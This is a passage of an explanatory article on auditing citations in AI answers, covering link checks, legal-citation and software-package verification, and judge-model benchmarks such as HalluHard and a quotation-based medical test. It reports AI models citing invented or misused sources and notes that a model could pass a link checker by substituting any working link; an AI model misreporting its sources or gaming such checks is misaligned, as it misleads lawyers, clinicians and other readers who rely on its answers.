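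A weaker model, GPT-5-nano, benefited less. In an early trial, 7.5% of its links still failed after up to 14 rounds of checking on some questions. It ran the program but kept proposing links that the program had already flagged.

### Working links to the wrong page

Urlhealth checks only whether a page loads, so a model could pass by replacing a broken link with any working one. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested links in research reports from 14 models and had a judge model decide whether each page was on the same topic as the claim. GPT-5.4's links failed just one of 2,159 checks, but the judge found only 93.7% of its citations relevant. Pixtral Large, an open model that rarely produced a usable report, had no broken links, but only 64.9% of its citations were relevant. The judge saw at most the first 5,000 characters of each page, so it may have missed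 relevant material further down.

In the same study, Onweller and colleagues report working links in 97.2% of checks for Claude Opus 4.6 and 94.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The remaining links were not necessarily invented, because the researchers count blocked pages as failures and do not separate stale links from invented ones.

A link can lead to the wrong page because the model gave the wrong address or because the site later changed the content at that address. An auditor should therefore save a copy of each page on the day of the answer and compare its title with the source cited in the answer. The auditor should check separately whether the page supports the claim.

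## How do the checks differ in law and software?

It is usually easier to check whether a court case or a piece of published code exists than whether a journal article does, because courts and software registries keep official records. An auditor looking for an article has to search several databases, none of them complete. Checking whether a source supports the answer takes different tests. A court decision can be real and correctly quoted but no longer be the law, and a real software package may lack the function recommended in the answer.

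### Five checks on a cited case

Lawyers in the United States usually cite a case by its name and its place in a reporter, a series of volumes that prints court decisions. *Obergefell v. Hodges*, 576 U.S. 644 (2015), starts on page 644 of volume 576 of the *United States Reports*. A decision that no reporter has printed may have a docket number, which the court assigns when someone files the case, or a number from a commercial database. An auditor can check the citation in five steps:

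1. Look up the citation or docket number and see whether it leads to a decision.
2. Compare the name, court and year with those in the answer. An invented case can carry the volume and page of a real one, just as a fabricated article can carry a working DOI.
3. Search the decision for any words that the answer quotes.
4. Read the decision to find its holding, which is the court's ruling on the legal question that decided the case, and compare it with the claim.
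5. Find out whether a later decision has overruled it.

Free Law Project, a nonprofit that publishes court records, offers a free tool for the first step. As Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, a version for developers compares all the citations in a brief with more than 18 million on the project's CourtListener site and flags any it can't find. A flagged citation may still be real. Federal courts keep their dockets and filings in one system, but most cases are in state courts, whose records are harder to search. A number such as 2010 U.S. Dist. LEXIS 144868 comes from LexisNexis's own database, so an auditor without a subscription may have to look for the case by name.

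Finding a case's name in a text search is weak evidence that the case exists, because court decisions about invented cases often repeat the false citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how legal databases represent these citations.

The third step catches errors that a citation lookup misses. In April 2026 a federal appeals court criticised a lawyer over briefs prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, an AI research tool. The briefs cited real authorities but contained false quotations, according to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026).

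An answer can nearly match the wording of its source and still misrepresent it. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) describes an answer in which a research tool said a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they created in the game *Second Life*. The decision contains nearly the same words, but the court was describing an announcement by the game's owner. A text search would have found the passage without revealing the error, so someone had to read it to see whose promise it was.

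For the fifth step, lawyers use a citator, a service that tracks how later decisions have treated a case. A red flag on Westlaw means that a case is no longer good law on at least one point, which may not be the point in the answer. An answer can also be wrong even if the case it cites has no flag. Lexis+ AI presented a rule on car searches from a case called *Arturo D.* as current law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that had overturned it. A citator check of *Lopez* alone would not have revealed the mistake.

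### A test of legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues tested three products that search a legal database and pass the results to a language model: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. For comparison, they asked GPT-4 the same questions without access to outside sources. The tests ran from March to May 2024.

The team registered its 202 questions publicly before the tests so that it could not pick those that produced the most errors:

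- 80 general research questions, including some from bar exam practice
- 70 questions on points that vary between courts or had changed over time
- 30 questions about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion
- 22 questions based on a mistaken view of the law

People with legal training graded every answer by hand. They first judged correctness, and one false statement was enough to make a whole answer incorrect. If the answer was correct, they judged groundedness, meaning whether its key claims cited legal sources that supported them. The team illustrates the labels with possible answers to the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

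| Answer | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges* | Correct and grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Correct but misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct but ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No | Incorrect | Hallucinated |
| A refusal to answer | Refusal | Incomplete |

To test the grading, another person re-marked 48 of the answers without seeing the original labels. The new labels matched the originals in 85.4% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77. This is good agreement for such a difficult task, though about one answer in seven was labeled differently.

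| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | About 20% | 62% | More than 1 in 6 |

GPT-4 hallucinated in 43% of its answers, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The comparison may make the legal tools look too good, because GPT-4 was prompted to cite case law and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

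Ask Practical Law AI looks about as reliable as Lexis+ AI in the last column only because it left most questions without a complete answer. Close to half of its complete answers were hallucinated, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI.

Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to contain an error. If Lexis+ AI had made errors at a constant rate per word, 350-word answers would have raised its hallucination rate from 17% to about 26%. On that rough estimate, length explains around half of the gap between the two tools' hallucination rates.

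### Why a real case can count as a hallucination

LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, meaning that the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues object that by this standard a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case, in answer to every question and never hallucinate. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it named a real case that a different judge had decided.

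They also say a misused case may be more dangerous than an invented one. A lawyer can expose an invented case by looking it up, but to catch a misused one, the lawyer has to read it and work out how much authority it carries. Until then, the citation makes the answer look more reliable than it is.

These are good reasons to count both errors, but the 17% and 33% figures include false statements, misread cases and overruled cases, so they don't measure how often the tools invented a case. The team counts overruled cases as misgrounded but concedes that they may still help lawyers start their research.

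Checking citations would have missed some outdated rules, because Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after writing the text and left out cases with a red flag. If so, a safeguard against bad citations also removed the evidence readers needed to see that the rule was outdated.

### Objections to the study

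The first version of the study, in May 2024, covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters replied in a statement that Practical Law was not intended for researching primary law such as cases and statutes (Artificial Lawyer, *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle*, 2024). A law firm's technology specialist made the same complaint (LawNext, *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate*, 2024).

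The objection was fair, but the researchers had asked for access to the Westlaw tool three times and Thomson Reuters had refused. The company gave them access after the first results came out. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports that the Westlaw tool then hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of Lexis+ AI.

Thomson Reuters responded that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy, "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). Both this figure and the study's 42% could be right, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions and do not claim to have measured the error rate in everyday use. They were testing whether the tools had eliminated hallucinations, as some of the marketing suggested, and their results show that the tools had not. Thomson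 Reuters has not published the data behind its 90% figure, so nobody outside the company can check it.

LexisNexis told Legal Dive that its own analysis suggested a much lower rate of hallucination, and that "linked" meant users could review the source through a hyperlink. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, it also publicised the study's finding that its product outperformed Ask Practical Law AI.

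The word "hallucination" is also disputed. Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, prefers "errors" or "inaccuracies" because many people take "hallucination" to mean only fabrication. Dahn runs product management for Westlaw and so has an interest in the milder word, but the confusion is real. A lawyer who reads that a tool hallucinates a third of the time may well think that a third of its answers cite invented cases.

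The results are also old. LLRX urges caution in applying them in 2026 because LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have both released new products. The questions are still useful, and Fan and colleagues reused many of them to test newer models in *HalluHard*.

### Counting court decisions

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts the total at 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026. Hicks reports that more than 800 cases involve licensed lawyers, but most involve people representing themselves.

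This count is not a hallucination rate, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI or how many citations those filings contained. The count is also incomplete. An invented case usually enters the database only if someone notices it, a court discusses it in a decision, and Charlotin finds that decision. Coverage is strongest in the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. Charlotin says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database misses some fake citations and includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. A separate British list, which Lee (2026) describes in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, also combines suspected and confirmed cases.

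Changes in the count are hard to interpret for the same reasons. It rose from 149 in June 2025 to 690 that December. According to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), better detection is unlikely to explain the rise, because it should also have turned up many cases from 2023 and 2024. But if a court overlooked a fake citation in 2023, it left no decision about it for anyone to find later.

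The quarterly figures fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 in the fourth quarter by late November. Charlotin mainly credits better AI tools. That may be right, but courts may also have become less likely to write about such cases, and the latest decisions may not have reached the database yet. The count also depends on how many filings use AI. It fell by 19% between the first and third quarters, which would mean a 59% fall in cases per AI-assisted filing if the number of those filings had doubled, but a 63% rise if it had halved.

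### Looking up packages and functions

Answers to programming questions seldom cite sources, but they rely on packages, which are bundles of ready-made code that programmers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and CRAN for R. A package contains functions, each of which performs a task such as opening a file. A nonexistent package or function in an answer is the equivalent of a fabricated reference.

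An auditor can check the code in four steps:

1. List every package that the answer installs or imports.
2. Look up each name in the official registry, along with the version number if the answer gives one.
3. Install the package on an isolated test machine and see whether it contains the functions in the answer.
4. Compare the arguments, which are the inputs and settings given to each function, with those it accepts.

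Searching a public registry for the package names in a model's code can raise false alarms. Python programmers install a package called Pillow but import it under the name PIL, and some modules come with Python rather than from a registry. Companies also have private packages that public registries don't list.

The search can also pass a package the model invented, because almost anyone can publish code under an unused name. An attacker may do this after noticing that models keep recommending a package that does not exist. An auditor should check that the package's first release came before the model's answer, and not treat a match as proof that the code is safe.

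### The coding part of HalluHard

Fan and colleagues tested models on 200 coding questions about Python, R, Scala and Elixir. After each answer, another model wrote a follow-up question, until every conversation had three answers. This gave 600 responses per model. GPT-5-mini, with web search, judged whether each response contained any of three errors:

- **Installation:** a command for a package or version that does not exist, such as `pip install pandas-pro==9.4.1`.
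- **Import:** a request to load a missing package, or something that a real package does not contain, such as `from numpy import dataframe`.
- **Function call:** the use of a missing function, such as `pandas.read_jsonl("data.jsonl")`, or of an invented argument for a real one.

HalluHard scores individual claims in its other subjects. That does not work well for code, because an answer can define its own functions. If a response defines a function called `clean_dates` and uses it later, a web search for that name may find nothing, although the code is fine. For code, the judge therefore reads the whole response and marks it as hallucinated if it finds any error.

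| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 32.2% | 15.8% |

Search halved the rate for GPT-5.2. The small rise for Claude, about 20 of 600 responses, could be due to chance.

These figures are rates per response, not per line of code. If each response had ten imports and function calls in total, and errors occurred independently, a rate of 29.0% would mean that about 3.4% of those imports and calls were wrong. HalluHard's overall averages combine these per-response rates with per-claim rates from the other subjects, so they have no clear unit.

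The rate also tended to fall in later turns of a conversation. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the questions becoming narrower, for example from building a whole program to fixing one function.

Function-call errors were more common than installation or import errors, so an auditor who only looked up package names would miss the most common kind. For many of these checks, a test installation would be more reliable than a judge model because it shows directly what a package contains.

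### What the registers leave to experts

| Question | Law | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | Look up the citation and compare the case name | Look up the package and version |
| Does it contain what the answer uses? | Search for the quotation | Check the function and its arguments |
| Is it still valid? | Use a citator, then read which point the later court rejected | Check the version that the programmer has |
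| Does it do what the answer needs? | Read the holding and decide whether it applies | Run the code and check the result |

In software, a program can do most of the checking in the first three rows. For example, the Python package pandas removed its `DataFrame.append` function in version 2.0. Code that uses it works with older versions and fails with newer ones, so once the auditor knows which version the programmer has, a test run shows whether the code works.

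In law, a program can handle little beyond the first two rows. A decision may bind courts in one state and not in another, and a citator cannot determine whether the decision fits a client's facts. Retrieving the right documents does not prevent hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues found that reasoning errors contributed to 61% of the Westlaw tool's hallucinations, often when the search results looked relevant. According to one answer, the Nebraska Supreme Court reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law. Both courts and both cases exist, but a lawyer would know at once that such a reversal is impossible.

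Running code replaces some of this expert reading, but someone still has to know what the correct result looks like. A statistical function can exist, accept every argument and produce a plausible number, yet be the wrong test for the data. HalluHard's three error types do not cover this mistake, so a response can pass its coding check and still give a scientist the wrong result.

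## How is it decided whether a source supports a claim?

To find out whether a source supports a claim, someone has to read the source with the claim in hand. Large audits give most of this reading to a judge model, which is a language model that checks another model's claims or citations. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Pair each claim with its citation.
3. Fetch the text of the cited source.
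4. Ask the judge whether that text supports the claim.

Auditors carry out these steps differently, so the same answer can pass one audit and fail another. For example, if a source supports three of the four facts in a sentence, an auditor who treats the sentence as one claim will fail all of it, while one who splits it into four claims will fail only the unsupported one.

### Checking medical answers against whole pages

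*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an automatic procedure called SourceCheckup. It is the preprint of a study that *Nature Communications* published in 2025.

The team collected 400 pages each from the Mayo Clinic's patient website, the doctors' reference UpToDate and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. GPT-4 wrote one question from each page. In January 2024, the researchers gave the 1,200 questions to GPT-4 with Bing search and to four models without search, asking for a short answer and a list of sources for each question. Newer models have since replaced all of them.

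GPT-4 then split the answers into statements. For example, it split a sentence about how many men and women with a certain gene variant develop iron overload disease into two statements, one for each sex. The software downloaded the cited pages, except those that failed to load, and GPT-4 compared each statement with every downloaded page that its answer cited. The team counted a statement as supported if at least one of those pages supported it.

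With this rule, nobody has to match each statement to its source, which is hard when a model lists all its links at the end. But the rule is generous, because a statement with a footnote to the wrong page still passes if another listed page supports it. Irrelevant sources don't lower the score either, and about two-thirds of Gemini Pro's working links supported nothing in the answer.

The preprint reports these results:

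| Model | Links that worked | Statements supported | Answers with every statement supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with search | 99.2% | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 42.2% | 22.7% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62.1% | 25.2% | 13.7% |
| Mistral Medium | 53.6% | 21.9% | 12.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 41.3% | 14.3% | 7.6% |

Even with search, only 69.4% of GPT-4's statements were supported. Many of the unsupported statements probably came from answers that cited nothing, since more than 20% of its answers had no sources despite the instructions. If those answers were as long as the others, they contained about two-thirds of the unsupported statements, and roughly 87% of the statements in the answers that did cite sources were supported. The 69.4% figure combines two different faults, leaving out sources and misreporting them.

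Support also varied with the type of question. The sources cited by GPT-4 with search supported every statement in nearly 80% of its answers to the Mayo Clinic questions, but in only about 30% of its answers to the Reddit questions. Wu and colleagues point out that the Reddit questions are more open-ended and often need several sources.

Three doctors reviewed 284 pairs of statements and sources to test the judge, GPT-4. GPT-4 agreed with each doctor on 81% to 88% of pairs, and the doctors agreed with one another on 83% to 88%, so GPT-4 was about as consistent with the doctors as they were with each other. It agreed with the majority of the doctors on 88.0% of pairs, while two doctors agreed with each other on 85.2% on average. The higher figure doesn't show that GPT-4 was better than a doctor, because a majority of three is more reliable than one person. The doctors were asked whether GPT-4's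 verdict was correct, so they apparently saw it before deciding, which may have raised the agreement.

Doctors also reviewed 110 pairs in which GPT-4 had found no support for a statement from the version with search, and they agreed with GPT-4 on 105. This is good evidence that GPT-4 was usually right when it found no support, but it doesn't show how many unsupported statements GPT-4 missed.

### Separate verdicts on reference and content

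In HalluHard, Fan and colleagues compare each claim with its own reference and give separate verdicts on the reference and the content. The benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each in law, research and medicine, and 200 in coding, where the judge looks for faulty code instead. Most of the legal questions come from the earlier test of legal research tools. The research questions come from preprint abstracts. Half of these preprints have 5 to 30 citations, and half have more than 1,000. The medical questions come from published guidelines.

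As in the coding part, each conversation has three answers. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources next to the factual claims.

To limit the cost, the team used 100 of the 250 questions in each of the three subjects and judged up to five claims from each answer. This gave at most 1,500 claims per model in each subject. The judging works as follows:

1. A model extracts claims that come with a reference.
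2. The judge, GPT-5 mini, searches the web for the cited source, in up to five rounds of five results each.
3. The software opens the most promising pages and PDF files and keeps the passages closest to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
4. The judge decides whether the reference is real and correct, and whether the source fully supports the claim.

If the judge can't decide from these passages, a model with its own web search takes over.

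A claim counts as hallucinated if either its reference or its content fails, and partial support counts as a failure. If the reference fails, the content automatically fails too, because there is no confirmed source to compare it with.

The share of claims that the judge marked as hallucinated was:

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% |
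| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| GPT-5 nano | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% |

Search helped both models greatly in research and medicine, but in law it helped only Claude. GPT-5.2's small rise in law probably means little, because its rate there also varied with reasoning effort, with no steady trend. The rate was 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high.

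In all three subjects, hallucination rates tended to rise as conversations went on. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models were building on their own earlier mistakes. In the research conversations, between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answers appeared again later, so repeated references may explain only part of the rise.

### Sound references, unsupported claims

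On the research questions, search prevented most of the faulty references but left many claims without support.

Because a failed reference also fails the content, the failure rate for content includes both kinds of error. If r is the share of claims with a failed reference and c is the share with failed content, the failure rate among claims with a sound reference is

u = (c − r) / (1 − r)

| Model | Reference failed | Content failed | Content failed, among sound references |
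|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 24% |

When GPT-5.2 cited a sound reference, about half of its claims still went beyond the source. With search, Claude's rate was half of GPT-5.2's. Part of that difference may come from their choice of sources. Claude cited more encyclopedic pages, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, which the models often could not open. A model could therefore do worse on this test by citing original research instead of an encyclopedia, even if specialists would prefer the paper.

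The judge can download a complete paper but normally receives only about 1,500 words of it. If the software picks the wrong passages, the judge may reject a claim that the paper supports elsewhere. SourceCheckup avoids this problem by giving GPT-4 the whole page, but this makes each comparison longer and more expensive.

### Comparing HalluHard's judge with people

Two postgraduate students checked about 120 claims in 10 answers to research questions. This took around 10 hours, because they had to understand the papers first. The table shows how often three automatic judges agreed with the students' joint verdicts.

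| Comparison | Agreement on references | Agreement on content |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search, with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE, an earlier checker, with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

SAFE reads only the short extracts a search engine displays. In one case it rejected a claim about particle physics because the extracts did not mention it, while HalluHard's judge found the supporting passage in the article. Missing context explained about half of the cases where HalluHard's judge was right about the content and SAFE was wrong.

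HalluHard's judge agreed with the students on content more often than the OpenAI model did, but only by about four claims. Ten answers on research questions are also little evidence of how well the judge reads court decisions or medical guidelines. In the team's further check of 100 claims about law, a person agreed with 94% of the judge's verdicts on references and 86% of those on content. That person reviewed the judge's verdicts instead of assessing the claims independently, so the agreement may be too high.

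In some of the disagreements, the judge was strict about references. It rejected a real physics education article because the answer listed the pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645, as in the publisher's record. It also rejected a real appeals court decision because it could not confirm the volume and page. The reference failure rates of 6.4% and 7.0% therefore include real documents and are not fabrication rates.

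### Claims that HalluHard leaves out

A false claim without a reference does not affect HalluHard's score. Suppose an answer makes ten claims and gives references for six, and five of those references are sound and support their claims. HalluHard's hallucination rate would be one in six, or 17%. If the four claims without references also counted as failures, the rate would be five in ten, or 50%.

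The instruction to cite sources should reduce this problem, but Fan and colleagues do not report how many claims still lacked a reference. An auditor who uses their method should publish that number next to the hallucination rate.

The judge is instructed not to record a hallucination when a paywall or technical fault prevents it from opening a source. The measured hallucination rate may therefore be too low in fields where much of the literature is behind paywalls.

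### A quotation for every claim

A model can pass both of these tests by citing a long guideline that supports the claim somewhere. The reader still has to find the passage, and a busy clinician may not have time. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can spare readers that search by attaching to each claim a word-for-word quotation that supports it on its own.

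The team used four American guidelines on heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. GPT-4o mini wrote three questions from each of 74 sections, 222 in total: one asking for a fact, one about a single patient's case, and one about how to discuss the options with a patient. DeepSeek V4 Flash then selected the guideline sections relevant to each question, and all 14 models received the same sections.

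These conditions were favourable because the guidelines contained the answers and DeepSeek found the section each question was based on about 92% of the time. The models also only had to write two or three short sentences and copy a short supporting passage after each claim.

Zhang and colleagues treat each sentence that makes a clinical claim as one claim and check it in stages:

1. **Cited:** the claim has a quotation attached. A quotation counts only for the nearest claim before it.
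2. **Quoted exactly:** software finds the quotation in the cited section. It ignores differences in capitals, spacing and typography, and allows an ellipsis.
3. **Fully supported:** a judge model, again DeepSeek V4 Flash, finds that the exact quotations support every point of the claim. It sees the question, the claim and the quotations, but not the rest of the guideline.

The percentages in the table are shares of all the model's claims, so a claim that fails at one stage also fails at every later one.

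| Model | Claims | Cited | Quoted exactly | Fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 568 | 100.0% | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 612 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 661 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 33.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 570 | 49.6% | 36.3% | 13.2% |

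Some of the smaller models failed at steps that come before the judge. Only 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations matched the guideline. GPT-4.1 mini tended to put all its quotations at the end of the answer, where the pairing rule credits them only to the last claim. When the team let each quotation cover up to five preceding claims, the share of GPT-4.1 mini's claims with a citation rose from 49.6% to 86.3%, so its low score is partly due to where it put the quotations.

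Claude Opus 5 copied every quotation correctly, and nearly all of them supported at least part of the claim they were cited for, but only 37.1% of its claims were fully supported.

### Why did Claude Opus 5 score so low?

For 347 of the 401 claims that their quotations did not fully support, the judge's reason was that Claude had added a detail missing from the quotation. The judge found no claim that contradicted its quotation.

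Many of these details were in the guideline sections Claude had received. Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Flash search the same sections for better quotations, and it found them for 316 claims. With the 244 claims that already had full support, that makes 560 out of 658, or 85.1%. Much of the gap therefore came from poorly chosen quotations rather than invention.

The other 98 claims divide as follows:

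- 54 overstated what the quotation said.
- 29 contained an added point for which the search found no supporting passage.
- 13 had no exact quotation.
- 2 had a quotation that supported none of the claim.

The 85.1% may be too high, because the same model had judged the original quotations and nobody checked by hand whether the new ones supported the claims. Software confirmed only that the passages were in the guideline. Even so, the 37.1% does not mean that Claude invented the remaining 62.9%.

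The team also made the task harder by asking for a short passage, because a model that followed this instruction closely might quote too little. When the team asked instead for a passage that supported every point in the claim, Claude's full-support rate rose to 54.0% and GPT-5.4's to 88.2%. Quotations became about 27% longer across all the models.

Claude's long sentences were a smaller cause of its gap with GPT-5.4. More than half of Claude's claims with an exact quotation had at least 35 words, and only 28.1% of those had full support, compared with 59.3% of those under 25 words. If Claude had written the same mix of long and short claims as GPT-5.4, its rate of full support among claims with exact quotations would have risen from 38% to about 45%. GPT-5.4's rate was 77%, so length explains only about a sixth of the gap.

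Claude scored 43.4% and 43.2% in two repeats of the whole test, compared with the published 37.1%. GPT-5.4 scored between 75.6% and 81.3%. The scores also depended on the judge. Among claims with exact quotations, GPT-5 mini rated 38.9% of Claude's and 76.3% of GPT-5.4's as fully supported, while Grok 4.3 rated 29.6% and 64.1% that way. GPT-5.4 scored far higher than Claude with all three judges.

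Two of the researchers labelled 70 claims without seeing the main judge's verdicts. Both agreed closely with the judge (Cohen's kappa of 0.86 and 0.81). They accepted all 30 claims the judge had marked as fully supported. They also judged four or five of the 30 it had marked as partially supported to be fully supported, so the judge is probably a little too strict.

### One claim under three tests

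The three tests require different things of a claim:

| | SourceCheckup | HalluHard | Quotation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as one claim | A single statement | A single claim with a reference | A whole sentence |
| Where the support may be | Any page cited in the answer | The source cited for the claim | The attached quotations |
| What the judge reads | The whole page | About 1,500 words, mostly from the source | The quotations only |
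| Claim without its own citation | Passes if another cited page supports it | Left out | Fails |
| Partial support | No separate category | Fails | Fails, but has its own label |

A sentence by Claude Opus 5 shows how the results can differ. The model advised telling a patient about taking 81 milligrams of aspirin a day from the 12th week of pregnancy to lower the risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. The attached quotation from the guideline included the recommendation to have this conversation, the dose and the benefit, but not when to start.

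Zhang and colleagues do not say whether the guideline gives the starting week elsewhere. Suppose it does, two paragraphs later:

| Point in the claim | In the quotation | In the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the patient about aspirin | Yes | Yes |
| 81 milligrams a day | Yes | Yes |
| Start in week 12 | No | Yes, two paragraphs later |
| Lowers the risk of preeclampsia | Yes | Yes |

SourceCheckup would pass every point, because its judge reads the whole document. HalluHard would pass the claim if the later paragraph was among the passages its judge saw. The quotation test would mark the claim as partially supported and fail it. Claude could have passed by adding a second quotation that gave the starting week.

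Now suppose the guideline does not mention week 12 at all. The claim would fail the quotation test for the same reason as before, so an auditor cannot tell from the verdict alone whether the quotation was poorly chosen or the detail was invented. To find out, the auditor has to search the rest of the document.

Checking the whole document is better for finding out whether a model misreports its sources, while the quotation test is better for finding out whether readers can check an answer without opening anything else.

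### How should partial support be counted?

Much of the disagreement between judges is about claims that go slightly beyond their source. In one HalluHard case, a model cited a book on learning for the advice that teachers should treat struggle as a normal part of learning, and added sample questions for physics students. The judge rejected the claim because the questions were not in the book, but the OpenAI model accepted them as illustrations of the book's advice.

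The judge can also be too lenient. A model cited a trademark case about the name "Fish-Fri" for a general rule on puns in brand names. The judge accepted the citation because the court had discussed the name's phonetic spelling, but the human reviewer rejected it because the court had not stated the general rule. A lawyer who relied on the answer could have miscited the case.

The two students in the HalluHard study also disagreed about how strict to be. One wanted the source to contain the claim's specific terms, while the other accepted different wording if the idea was clearly there. Auditors should choose a standard before they start and give the judge examples of acceptable paraphrases.

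A separate label for partial support keeps these cases visible, but the scoring rule still has to define how the label counts. *An Evidence-Grounded Research Assistant for Functional Genomics and Drug Target Assessment* describes a tool that labels statements as supported, partial or unsupported. It fails any answer in which at least 30% of the statements are unsupported. An answer whose statements were all labelled partial would pass this rule, although the tool's overall review could still reject it. The tool also marks a statement down if its gene and variant identifiers do not appear in the evidence, a simple safeguard that other auditors could copy.

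For specialist answers, the type of shortfall matters more than the label. Zhang and colleagues distinguish four:

- **Unsupported addition:** the claim adds a point that the quotation does not mention, such as the starting week for aspirin.
- **Strength inflation:** the source says that doctors may consider a treatment, and the claim says that they should use it.
- **Scope inflation:** the source makes a recommendation for people with diabetes, and the claim applies it to everyone.
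- **Causal upgrade:** the source reports that two things occur together, and the claim says that one causes the other.

An unsupported addition may be true and easy to confirm elsewhere in the document. The other three change what the source says, so a better quotation from the same passage would only make the error easier to see. The main judge found that 8% of Claude Opus 5's claims with an exact quotation were overstated in one of these ways, compared with 5% of GPT-5.4's. The models differed much more on full support, with rates of 38% for Claude and 77% for GPT-5.4. But these counts depend on the judge. GPT-5 mini found 37 overstated claims by Claude, while DeepSeek V4 Flash found 54.

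An auditor can preserve these differences in the results by listing the points in each claim and recording whether each one is supported, overstated, missing from the source or contradicted by it. The strict rate is the share of claims in which every point is supported, and a looser rate can be calculated from the same records. If the audit uses quotations, the auditor needs to search the full document for each missing point before calling it invented.

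## How are claims checked when the answer gives no source?

When an answer has no citations, the auditor has no document to open. As Naser's audit showed, models often give no sources unless asked, and benchmarks such as HalluHard leave out claims without a reference. An auditor who wants to include these claims has to look for evidence independently, usually in four steps:

1. Extract the claims from the answer.
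2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own.
3. Search a chosen body of knowledge, such as Wikipedia, the web or a set of scientific papers.
4. Decide whether the search results support the claim.

Suppose a model writes, "Metformin is usually the first drug for type 2 diabetes. It reduces the sugar that the liver releases, but doctors stop it if filtration falls below 30. Ask your doctor before changing your dose." This passage contains three claims and some advice, which can't be true or false. The claim about filtration would make a poor search query because it names neither the drug nor the organ. A better version is "Doctors stop metformin if a patient's kidneys filter less than 30 millilitres a minute."

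Rewriting can introduce errors. If it drops the word "usually" from the claim about the first drug, the checker tests a stronger claim than the model made and may reject it because of the exceptions.

### From FActScore to VeriScore

FActScore (2023) popularized the method of splitting an answer into short facts and checking each one. It applies this to biographies and calculates the share of facts that Wikipedia supports. Each biography is about one person, so the software knows which article to search, but a single article rarely covers a specialist answer.

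SAFE, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. A language model rewrites each fact to stand alone, discards any that are irrelevant to the question, and sends several queries to the search engine. VeriScore, from the same year, also searches Google but extracts only verifiable claims, skipping the advice, opinions and hypothetical cases that earlier tools had tried to check.

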